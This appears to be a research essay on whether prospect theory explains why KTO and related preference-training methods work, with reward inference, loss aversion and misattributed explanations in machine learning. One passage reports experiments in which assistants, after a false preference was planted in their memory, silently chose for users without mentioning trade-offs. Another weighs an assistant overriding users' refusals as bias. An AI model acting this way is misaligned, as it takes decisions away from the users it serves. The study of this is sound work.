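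The resulting method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), did well against KTO. Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On the Anthropic-HH preference data, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning by only about half as much as DPO did. The plain classifier also trailed DPO, but subtracting the midpoint improved it with both models on both datasets, and it then beat DPO in two of the four combinations.

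Jung and colleagues also simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback by counting only answers with the highest helpfulness score as good. BCO improved both models on all three datasets they built this way, while KTO did not improve the smaller model on two of them. In one test of the smaller model, each correction helped on its own, and the two together raised its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12.2 to 16.2 percent.

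The comparison may have been unfair to KTO. All the methods used a learning rate of one millionth, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend for KTO with a model of 8 billion parameters. KTO could also use the correction for prompts, so BCO's advantage in the simulated feedback is weak evidence about which curve is better.

The explanation is also incomplete, because Jung and colleagues' theorem covers the classifier's concave curve, not KTO's S-shaped one. It shows why single ratings can be enough to train a model, but not why KTO's formula works. Their classifier with the midpoint subtracted is almost the same as the concave version of KTO that did poorly in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments. The main difference is the reference point, so the two teams' results suggest that the best curve may depend on how one sets it.

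### Separating good answers from bad ones

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation. It argues that common training methods estimate the divergence between the probability distributions of good and bad answers, meaning how much the two differ. In its analysis, KTO estimates a measure called total variation distance, and BCO estimates another called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

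KTO's case is easy to work through. Suppose three answers to a prompt are possible. The first makes up 70 percent of the good examples and 10 percent of the bad ones, the second makes up 20 percent of each, and the third makes up 10 percent of the good examples and 70 percent of the bad ones. With equal weights and equal numbers of both kinds, the average objective for good examples plus that for bad examples is

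$$1 - \Big(\text{average of } \sigma(\beta z) \text{ over good examples} - \text{average over bad examples}\Big)$$

Training minimizes this by making the term in brackets as large as possible, which means pushing σ(βz) toward 1 for the first answer and toward 0 for the third. The second answer doesn't affect the term because it is equally common in both groups. The term then approaches 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of answers.

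This derivation doesn't require people to have an S-shaped value function. The S-shape is useful because it keeps every answer's score between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one answer can contribute. The derivation does require equal label weights, because unequal ones would produce a lopsided measure instead of the total variation distance.

Many different objectives fit this framework, so fitting it is weak evidence that an objective will work well. The framework is more useful as a source of new methods, since researchers can derive new objectives from other divergences. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, compared six such objectives with existing methods. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on data that distinguished complying with a request from refusing it. The table shows scores for the existing methods and four of the new objectives, with safety and general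 ability weighted equally.

| Method | Divergence | 7-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Its own | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| KTO | Total variation | 47.4 | 35.0 |
| BCO | Jensen–Shannon | 53.6 | 44.3 |
| New objective | Total variation | 58.5 | 45.1 |
| New objective | Jensen–Shannon | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| New objective | Pearson χ² | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| New objective | Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 63.9 | 57.1 |

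All six new objectives beat KTO with both models, and nearly all of the differences came from safety. Harmful requests from the SALAD benchmark succeeded against the larger model 68 percent of the time after training with KTO and 16 percent after training with the Pearson objective. A quarter of the safety score measures how clearly the model separates safe from harmful prompts internally, which is a feature the theory predicts, but the new objectives' advantage on SALAD does not depend on that measure.

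The table also shows that the theory doesn't fully explain the scores. KTO and the new total variation objective supposedly estimate the same distance, yet their scores differ by 10 to 11 points, so some other feature, such as KTO's reference point or the training settings, must affect the results.

Haldar and colleagues also extended the approach to mathematics, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each counts as good or bad depending on whether its reward is above or below the average. The average is again a kind of reference point, unrelated to anyone's feelings. The new objectives ranked ahead of the standard method, GRPO, in 30 of 36 comparisons, though often by small margins. For one small model, they scored between 72.3 and 72.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 71.7 percent for GRPO.

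### The case for a psychological explanation

Liu and colleagues make the most ambitious case that psychology explains why training methods succeed. They begin with the advantage of online training, which uses a model's own fresh answers, over offline training, which uses a fixed collection. In prospect theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its perceived probability. They therefore argue that developers who want to maximize the value people perceive should train on answers in the proportions that people expect the model to produce them.

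They support this with a bound on the error from training on a different mix of answers:

$$|u_\omega - u_Q| \le \sqrt{2}\;\|v\|_\infty \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

The left side is the difference between the value of the model's answers under the perceived probabilities ω and their value under the training mix Q. On the right, ‖v‖∞ is the value function's largest possible size. The closer Q is to ω, the smaller the possible error. People's perceptions roughly follow what the model produces, so fresh answers from the model should be closer to ω than answers from another model.

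This part of the argument does not need prospect theory. If people perceived probabilities perfectly, ω would be the model's actual distribution and fresh answers would match it exactly, so the advantage of online training would be easier to explain. Liu and colleagues also mention non-psychological explanations, such as fresh answers covering more of what the model might write, and describe their own explanation as complementary.

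The next step is to justify clipping with probability weighting. The table shows how clipping and regular updates to the reference model together affected Llama3-8B-Instruct's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Objective | Offline | Offline with both changes | Online | Online with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.07 | 24.82 | 24.96 | 26.84 |
| KTO | 17.40 | 22.19 | 22.45 | 22.79 |
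| GRPO | 15.52 | 25.24 | 25.05 | 26.10 |

Closing the gap between offline and online training has practical value because offline GRPO with both changes took less than a sixth as long to run as online GRPO.

The match is weaker without the adjustment for length. KTO's unadjusted win rate rose only from 14.13 to 14.70 percent with both changes, while online KTO reached 19.47 percent. The result also depended on which model supplied the answers. When Liu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma2-27B-Instruct with DPO, the two changes together raised its adjusted win rate to 67.5 percent with answers from one model but only to 56.3 percent with answers from another. Online training reached 66.5 percent.

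The last column of the table is the best test of the psychology. Under the theory, online training is good but imperfect because fresh answers reflect what the model produces rather than what people perceive, so correcting for this should improve online training too. All three scores rose, but by only 0.3 to 1.9 points, and the standard error of a single score was about 1.4 points. The improvements could easily be due to chance.

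The assumption that people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of money is doubtful. Participants in a typical prospect-theory experiment read that they have, say, a 20 percent chance of winning a prize, whereas a chatbot user reads one answer and sees no probabilities. The original KTO paper left out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of a model's possible answers.

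The derivation also has a problem. Suppose the trained model and the reference model both give two possible next words probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. If people's perceived probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the real ones, as in Liu and colleagues' approximation with γ = 0.5, the words should appear about 75 and 25 percent of the time. But their rule for ignoring pieces of text depends only on the ratio between the two models' probabilities. That ratio is 1 for both words, so the rule rejects them equally often and the mix stays at 90 and 10 percent.

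The rule does not produce the intended distortion, because the text comes from the reference model itself rather than from a distorted version of it. This matters especially in the recommended setup, where frequent updates keep the reference model close to the model being trained. Most of the ratios are then near 1, so the rule distorts very little.

The experiments also don't directly involve human perception. A reward model labeled the training answers for instruction-following, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Both models partly reflect human preferences, but they don't measure how people perceive probabilities.

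The results in mathematics are even harder to attribute to perception, because Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when the model generated new solutions 64 times less often. With clipping and regular updates to the reference model, it matched fully online training, with both solving 59.3 percent of the test problems.

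A proof or a sum is right or wrong however people perceive it, and Liu and colleagues call human utility "seemingly irrelevant" here. They suggest that the method might still help because models reason in human language. That is possible but vague, and it doesn't explain why distorting probabilities would lead to more correct answers. Stability is a simpler explanation for the results on both tasks. Old answers become less suitable as the model changes, and clipping and an up-to-date reference model keep any single answer from changing the model too much.

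### Which explanations predict different results?

The explanations based on wrong labels, majority preferences and total variation distance are compatible because they describe the same formula. With equal weights, KTO pushes an answer up if it appears more often among the good examples than among the bad ones. This holds whether the minority of conflicting labels comes from careless clicks or from sincere disagreement. All three explanations are also compatible with the history of KTO, since prospect theory could have led its inventors to a curve that works for other reasons.

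If KTO succeeds because of its flat ends, its performance should fall less than BCO's as the share of random label errors grows. BCO beat KTO in both Jung and colleagues' experiments and the 2026 comparison by Haldar and colleagues, but neither team varied the share of wrong labels. A fair test would flip a known share of labels at random and tune each method separately.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also predict that DPO will beat KTO when preference data contains little enough noise and contradiction. The safety results are a possible counterexample. Whether a model complied or refused is usually clearer than which of two helpful answers is better, so the safety labels probably contained fewer contradictions than ordinary preference data. KTO still outscored DPO by nearly 5 points with both models. If the labels were clean, KTO's tolerance of noise can't explain its lead.

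Loss aversion and noise tolerance imply different label weights. If KTO works because it matches users' psychology, the best ratio of weights should follow those users' λ. If it works because conflicting labels cancel out, giving them equal influence should work best, and unequal weights should do more harm as disagreement increases. The poor results with double weight on undesirable answers favor noise tolerance, but they come from one dataset with a fixed amount of disagreement.

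The perceptual and stability explanations for *Humanline* lead to different predictions about which settings should work. If clipping helps because it imitates perception, the best limits should depend on how people perceive the text, and there is no reason to expect the same limits to suit a task graded by a program. Liu and colleagues found that identical clipping limits worked well for both following instructions and mathematics. This favors the stability explanation, though a stronger test would measure how likely readers think different answers are, then check whether clipping limits based on those judgments beat limits chosen by ordinary tuning.

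## When does an AI method need the psychology to be right?

An AI method needs the psychology to be right when it uses the psychology to measure something. Ethayarajh and colleagues used prospect theory as a source of ideas for a training objective, and an objective that trains good models is useful even if nobody's preferences follow the value function that inspired it. Other AI systems do reward inference, which uses a psychological model to work out people's preferences from their behavior. An error in the model then affects every result. If the system has the wrong value for λ, the strength of loss aversion, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

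### Reading a wish from a refusal

Suppose a scheduling assistant proposes a plan with even odds of saving the user 150 minutes or costing 100, and the user declines. Let g be the value to the user of a minute saved and l the value of a minute lost, before any loss aversion. Without curvature or probability weighting, the user declines when

$$150\,g < 100\,\lambda\, l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{g}{l} < \frac{\lambda}{1.5}$$

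The assistant sees the refusal but not λ. What it should conclude about g and l depends on the λ it assumes:

| Assumed λ | Value of a saved minute, compared with a lost one | Could the user value every minute alike? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than 0.33 | No |
| 1 | Less than 0.67 | No |
| 1.31 | Less than 0.87 | No |
| 1.955 | Less than 1.30 | Yes |
| 2.25 | Less than 1.50 | Yes |

With a λ of 2.25, the possible loss weighs as much as 225 saved minutes, so the user could refuse the plan even if they value every minute equally. With a λ of 1, the plan counts as an average gain of 25 minutes, so the assistant must infer from the refusal that the user values a saved minute at less than two thirds of a lost one. Perhaps the user has no use for spare time but would miss a meeting by running late.

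These conclusions lead to different decisions. Suppose the assistant can spend 20 minutes of the user's time today to save 25 tomorrow, with no uncertainty. If every minute counts equally and the user cares about the net result, this is a gain of 5 minutes. If a saved minute is worth less than two thirds of a lost one, the 25 minutes saved are worth less than 17 of the minutes spent, and the assistant should not make the trade.

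The averages from the two main meta-analyses, 1.31 and 1.955, fall on opposite sides of the dividing line at 1.5. Both averages come mostly from choices about money, and people may treat time differently.

Watching the user accept or refuse more plans of this kind would not help, because the choices depend only on λl/g. A user with a λ of 2 who values all minutes alike will make the same choices as a user with a λ of 1 who values a saved minute half as much as a lost one.

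### Why watching people is not enough

The same difficulty affects any attempt to infer wishes from behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two hidden parts: a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because one can always define a planner that produces that behavior whatever the person wants.

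Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work for inferring what a person wants from their behavior, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. Reversing both the person's goal and their skill at pursuing it also turns a sensible explanation into another that is about as simple. For example, someone who always takes the fastest route may want to save time and be good at it, or may want to waste time and be bad at it.

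This part of their argument is only partly formal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to write it. But few people would defend a language that makes the absurd explanations much more complicated.

They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot learn from any observation. People rely on such assumptions constantly and often agree about who is being irrational. In the scheduling example, the normative assumption is that the extra weight on lost minutes is a bias and not part of what the user wants, and even a perfect measurement of λ would not show whether that is true.

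*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about users who misperceive how well their choices turn out. For example, a user might notice only 80 percent of successes when choosing between two options that succeed 50 and 75 percent of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40 and 60 percent of the time. An assistant that sees only their choices can do no better than chance at telling which user it has.

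An assistant can sometimes do better by intervening. If it makes the user's favored option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. But this test doesn't identify the user who misses a fifth of all successes, because that user sees every failure correctly. There is little reason to expect it to reveal a constant λ, which is likewise a fixed distortion that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, although Biechy and colleagues did not study loss aversion. Few users would welcome an assistant that makes their choices fail to diagnose their biases.

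### How much damage does a wrong model do?

The damage is hard to measure with real people because researchers don't know for certain what those people want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known wishes and biases. They built 20 small random worlds with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An algorithm used up to 30 steps of a simulated person's behavior to calculate how probable each reward function was.

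The algorithm often failed badly when it assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, meaning that the person usually picks better options and makes only random mistakes. Sometimes it would have done better to ignore the person's behavior and keep its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias often gave better results than assuming noisy rationality, even when the algorithm had the strength of the bias wrong. This is encouraging for a developer who knows that a user is loss averse but not by how much, though it is less helpful if the user might be loss tolerant.

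When the algorithm knew the bias exactly, biased behavior was often more informative about the reward function than rational behavior. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. Far-sighted drivers merged between the same two cars whatever they wanted, so the algorithm learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). Short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and this difference raised the information gained to about 0.70 units.

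In the random worlds, the bias modeled on prospect theory was the only type that never made learning from a biased person better than learning from a rational one, at any strength. Chan and colleagues' version combined a loss-aversion multiplier with strongly diminishing sensitivity, so we can't tell which was responsible.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person's behavior is enough to infer their reward function. Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behavior and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. But the proof relies on a contrived case in which the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happened to observe.

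Their second theorem covers more natural cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward, where θ* describes what the person wants and θ̃ what the system infers. On the right, KL measures how far the person's true behavior π* differs from the assumed behavior π̃, and c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward. The theorem requires, roughly, that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive as the reward rises further. Under this condition, improving the model of the person lowers the limit on the error.

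Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When a system was built on the assumption of near-perfect play, its estimates of where they were trying to land were wrong, and the error shrank as its model came closer to how they played. Other experiments simulated short-sighted and inexperienced players, but none included loss aversion.

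In the scheduling example, the limit on g/l is proportional to λ, so a small error in λ does little harm. But credible estimates of λ run from below 1 to above 2, and an error that large can reverse the assistant's decision.

A wrong model of behavior may not cause any visible error in the calculation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the inferred reward is still well defined in that case, although it may not be the person's real one.

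### Recent tests and an alternative

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested prospect theory in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users compared the robot's possible actions, each with several possible outcomes, including a collision. Some users judged an action by its average outcome, while others followed prospect theory with a λ of 2.25 or 3.

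The learning algorithm did best when its assumptions matched the user's. When users followed prospect theory, an algorithm that assumed they cared only about averages kept choosing worse actions even when given more comparisons. Tung and colleagues suggest that it wrongly treated the users' attitude to risk as a difference in what they wanted. When users did care only about averages, the prospect-theory algorithm, which assumes loss aversion, did worse, probably because it had extra parameters to estimate.

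The experiment involved no people, and the simulated choices could be interpreted with the same equations that produced them. It is good evidence that a mismatch matters, but it doesn't show which model fits real users.

An AI method can also avoid choosing a theory of behavior. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on examples of behavior paired with the goals behind it, so the system learns directly to infer goals from behavior. The method scored close to the best possible on an earlier benchmark of biased behavior, and it inferred goals from very poor demonstrations in simulated robotics tasks.

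This works only if new users behave like the people in the examples and somebody already knows what those people wanted. In a robotics task, the experimenter can set the goal. For loss aversion, the true goal is in dispute, because someone would have to decide whether the people in the examples really wanted to avoid the bets they refused.

### When prediction is enough

A robot that only needs to predict what people will do depends less on the psychology being right, because it can check its predictions. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a model of people based on prospect theory and compared it with a noisy-rationality model.

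In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light meant a 500-dollar ticket, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people said they would stop even when the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red, although driving on was cheaper on average. The prospect-theory model predicted these answers much better than the noisily rational model, in which people never choose the worse option more often than the better one. When the chance was 95 percent, which made stopping the better choice, the two models did equally well.

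Kwon and colleagues then had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 percent of the time, for an average of 21 points. In a laboratory test, the 10 participants built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. They finished sooner with the robot that predicted this choice, because it reached for the cups they didn't want.

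Neither task tests loss aversion. The drivers weighed one fine against another, and the stackers weighed points against points. Diminishing sensitivity alone can explain the stackers' caution. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, the stable tower has a value of about 14.0 and the unstable one about 12.0:

$$20^{0.88} \approx 14.0, \qquad 0.2 \times 105^{0.88} \approx 12.0$$

But the full 1992 theory makes the wrong prediction. Its median probability weighting treats a 20 percent chance of a gain as about 26 percent, which raises the value of the unstable tower to about 15.7. The robot succeeded because Kwon and colleagues took a flexible formula from prospect theory and fitted its parameters to participants' own choices, which corrected the theory's error.

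### Does KTO maximize what users value?

The claim by Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO directly maximizes human utility depends on the raters' actual value function.

KTO's calculation does not use the raters' own loss aversion (λ). If two groups of raters gave the same thumbs up and thumbs down to the same answers, KTO with the same settings would train identical models from their data. This would be true even if a bad answer did as much harm as a good one did good for one group, and 2.25 times as much for the other.

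The same model need not suit both groups. Suppose an update makes 60 percent of answers better by one unit and 40 percent worse by one unit. The change in value is

$$0.6 - 0.4\,\lambda$$

This is +0.2 for the first group and −0.3 for the second. It is +0.4 for a loss-tolerant user with a λ of 0.5, and surveys by Chapman and colleagues suggest that loss tolerance is common, at least for small sums of money. No single model can maximize value for all these users, and a developer who wanted to maximize the total would have to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's losses.

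Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the label weights would correspond directly to λ only if training ended with every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. They also defend KTO's rough estimate of the reference point by arguing that a person's own estimate would be biased too, since people give too much weight to answers they have recently rated. That is plausible, but KTO's estimate and a person's could be biased in different directions.

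KTO maximizes the quantity labeled "utility" in its formula. Showing that this is the users' utility would require measuring how users value answers, which the KTO experiments did not do. The benchmark results don't depend on whether it is, because the raters' λ doesn't affect the score on a mathematics or programming test.

### How much each method depends on psychology

DPO needs nothing from prospect theory, but it does rely on a simple model of human choice. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

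$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that raters' limited attention undermines this assumption. Suppose one answer contains a subtle but serious error, and the true difference in reward is 10. If raters notice only a tenth of that difference, about 73 percent of them will choose the better answer. The same share would choose it if the difference were 1 and they noticed all of it. Someone who sees only the comparisons therefore can't tell a small flaw from a serious one that raters mostly missed.

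Xing gives an example in which most raters choose correctly in every pair, yet the fitted rewards rank the second-best answer first because attention varies from pair to pair. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, also contain more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce, and no single reward scale can represent these.

| Method | What it assumes about people | What goes wrong if the assumption is false | Dependence on the psychology |
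|---|---|---|---|
| **KTO** | They judge answers from a reference point, with diminishing sensitivity | The claim to maximize users' utility fails, but the trained model is the same | Low for training, high for the utility claim |
| **DPO** | Their choices depend only on differences in reward | The model can learn the wrong ranking of answers | None on prospect theory, moderate on the Bradley–Terry model |
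| **Humanline** | They distort the probabilities of text as they do those of money | Liu and colleagues' explanation of why clipping works fails, but the measured improvements remain | Low for training, high for the explanation |
| **Reward inference** | Their wishes produce their choices in a known way, including a known λ if outcomes are risky | The system misreads what they want and may act on the mistake | High |

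### Should a system correct for loss aversion?

Even an assistant that knew a user's λ would have to decide what to do about it. Suppose the user who declined the plan really values every minute equally and has a λ of 2.25. The assistant could respect the refusal and decline similar plans in future, or it could treat the refusal as a bias and accept them on the user's behalf.

The case for correction is strongest when the choice comes up often. A hundred independent plans of this kind would save 2,500 minutes on average, or about 42 hours, with less than a 2 percent chance of losing time overall. A user who refuses them one at a time gives up that saving and might regret it on seeing the total. If Oprea is right that much apparent loss aversion is a mistake, that also favors correction. Biechy and colleagues add that a system that only adapts to biased behavior can trap the user in it, so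 they want systems to separate informed preferences from biases.

One reason to serve people's choices as they stand is that the user may be right. Losing an hour may leave a child waiting outside a school, while saving an hour only allows a longer lunch. An apparent λ of 2.25 would then be an accurate judgment about time. Kwon and colleagues' robot served people's choices in this way when it helped them build the tower they preferred, although the other tower was worth slightly more on average.

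An assistant that corrects silently also takes a decision away from the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) proposes that a model must not silently assume things about users or decide for them. Its experiments suggest that assistants can easily break this rule. Two models always mentioned the trade-off in a difficult choice when their memory contained nothing relevant. After the experimenters planted a false preference in the memory, the models left out the trade-off and picked an option in 80 to 95 percent of answers.

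Asking users why they refused is not a complete solution. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often cited quality and personalization to explain when they wanted help with emails, but these concerns did not predict which emails they wanted help with.

It would be better for the assistant to explain what a hundred such plans would probably save and let the user set the policy. If the user still declines, that is much better evidence of a real preference than a single refusal. This approach also depends less on psychology, because the assistant needs only the odds and the number of minutes at stake to present the totals. To overrule the user, it would need a reliable λ for this person and this kind of choice, and a good reason to regard their loss aversion as a mistake.

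## What does a method's success show about the theory that inspired it?

A method's success is usually weak evidence for the theory that inspired it, because the method may work for other reasons. For example, searing a steak makes it taste better because it browns the surface, not because it seals in the juices, as many cooks used to believe.

How someone came up with an idea is a separate question from whether the idea is true. *Freedom in a Scientific Society* (2006) recounts that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the two questions their standard names, the context of discovery and the context of justification, in a 1938 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton had expected a good method of discovery to help establish its own results. In the 19th century, more philosophers came to think that scientists should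 judge an idea by testing its consequences, wherever it came from. Karl Popper later argued that how someone gets an idea has no bearing on whether it is justified.

Arabatzis argues in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery and the context of justification* that how an idea is found can't be neatly separated from how it is justified, and KTO illustrates the difficulty. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived their objective from prospect theory and called this a "more principled approach". A derivation can be both the way a team found a method and a reason to trust it, but it is a good reason only if the premises are true and every step preserves them. The team replaced so many parts of Tversky and Kahneman's formula that the evidence from gambling experiments no longer applies to the result, so support for KTO has to come from its own tests.

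### How much should a success change a belief?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let T be the claim that people value answers as prospect theory describes, and let S be a success, such as KTO beating a rival method. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\text{not } T \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the success was if the theory is true with how likely it was if the theory is false. The table uses made-up probabilities for someone who starts out 50 percent confident in the theory.

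| Chance of success if the theory is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |

Success is equally likely under the theory in both rows, but the rows differ in how likely it is under rival explanations. A result supports a theory only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the rival explanations were true. KTO's case is closer to the first row, because its tolerance of wrong labels would help it whether or not its curve resembles human psychology.

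About ten independent successes of the first kind would raise a belief as much as one of the second kind. A long table of benchmark scores doesn't provide ten independent successes, because the scores often come from a single trained model. Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If a team keeps adjusting a method until it wins, a published win might have a 95 percent chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 90 percent chance if it is false. Someone who gave the theory a 50 percent chance of being true should then raise that to only about 51 percent.

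Even the first row overstates how much KTO's success supports loss aversion. Default KTO weighs gains and losses equally, so its success is about as likely if people are loss-averse as if they are not. The last fraction in the formula is then about 1, and our belief in loss aversion should not change.

Evidence against the theory can also lower confidence in the method. Suppose a large study finds that people do not value answers as prospect theory describes. If such a study would find this 20 percent of the time when the theory is true and 90 percent of the time when it is false, the probability that the theory is true falls from 50 to about 18 percent. The chance that KTO succeeds in its next test then falls only from 55 to 52 percent with the probabilities in the first row, but from 35 to 19 percent with those in the second.

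A developer in the first situation therefore need not worry much about KTO if a replication of loss aversion fails, because KTO's existing test results stay the same. A failed replication with money would matter even less than the imagined study, since people might value text differently from money.

### Methods that outlived their explanations

Several well-known machine learning methods were originally justified in ways that turned out to be wrong or incomplete. One is batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Batch normalization rescales the numbers entering a layer so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across each small batch of training examples. The network then applies a scale and shift that it learns during training.

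Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization helps because it reduces "internal covariate shift". Each update to the early layers changes the inputs to the later ones, which therefore have to keep adapting.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and, during training, added random noise after the normalization, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the one without normalization. When they added the same amount of noise to the network without normalization, it failed to train.

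They also measured the shift by comparing the update a layer would make before and after the earlier layers changed. Batch normalization often made this shift larger. Other ways of rescaling the inputs allowed even more instability but worked about as well.

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the benefit to a smoother training objective instead. When the objective changes gradually, the best direction for a small step remains a good direction for a larger one, so training can go faster. Their measurements support this explanation, but their evidence against the old one is stronger. They found that the benefit remained when they removed the stability, but they did not test whether it would disappear without the smoothness.

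The old explanation survives in some textbooks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces batch normalization as the solution to internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats internal covariate shift and smoothness as complementary explanations, and calls smoothness the easier one to test. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), however, says the old explanation seems not to be valid.

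Adam, a method for choosing the size of each training step, was published in 2014 with a proof that it would converge on the best solution to a class of simple problems. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the proof relied on a false assumption, that the step sizes could never grow, and gave a simple problem on which Adam fails.

In one version of their problem, the task is to find the best number between −1 and 1, which is −1. The gradient is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. Ordinary gradient descent moves against the gradient, so its three moves are −3, +1 and +1 times the learning rate. These add up to −1, so it moves toward the best answer. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of the recent gradients' size, which shrinks the rare large step the most. With the settings that Reddi and colleagues analyze, the three moves become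 about −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97, again times the learning rate. These add up to +0.68, so Adam moves toward +1, the worst answer.

Engineers kept using Adam. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 leading language models, and every one whose developers disclosed the optimizer used a version of Adam or of a newer method called Muon. (Even Muon leaves some of a model's parameters to a version of Adam.)

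Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why the failure rarely appears in practice. Reddi and colleagues fixed Adam's settings and then built a problem on which they fail, while engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges, at least to the neighborhood of a solution, if it averages past gradients over a long enough period for the problem. They also find that smaller batches of data need a longer period. Adam's success never depended on the faulty proof, but the better proof helps engineers choose its settings.

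There is a similar puzzle about why the optimizer Muon works. Before each step, Muon takes the matrix of proposed changes to a layer and sets all of its singular values, which measure the size of the change in different directions, to about 1. Theorists have attributed Muon's success to the precise geometry of the resulting changes. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation with Kaon, a deliberately absurd optimizer that replaces the singular values with random noise. In tests on small language models, Kaon closely matched Muon. Removing only the largest singular values also improved on ordinary gradient descent but did not match Muon. Reshaping the proposed changes therefore matters, but the precise geometry that theorists credited does not seem to.

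### When a metaphor becomes a justification

These theories were about training, whereas KTO borrows from a different subject, as do many algorithms for problems such as planning delivery routes. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, complains that researchers who design such algorithms had gone from using metaphors as inspiration to using them as justification.

His main example is harmony search, which its inventors based on jazz musicians playing together. A "harmony" is a candidate solution, a "note" is the value of one variable, and the "harmony memory" is a set of solutions. In plain terms, the algorithm combines and randomly alters existing solutions. Dennis Weyland argued in 2010 that harmony search was a special case of a method from 1973. Over the next two years, Google Scholar results for "harmony search" grew from about 500 to almost 3,000.

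An algorithm can do well on tests and still be no better than a much simpler one. Sörensen describes a review of algorithms for designing water networks, whose inspirations included leaping frogs and the immune system. All of them did very well on the three or four small test problems that researchers used, but none could beat a simple procedure that takes one paragraph to explain. Researchers have continued to publish algorithms of this kind, and *Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) reports that there are now more than 500.

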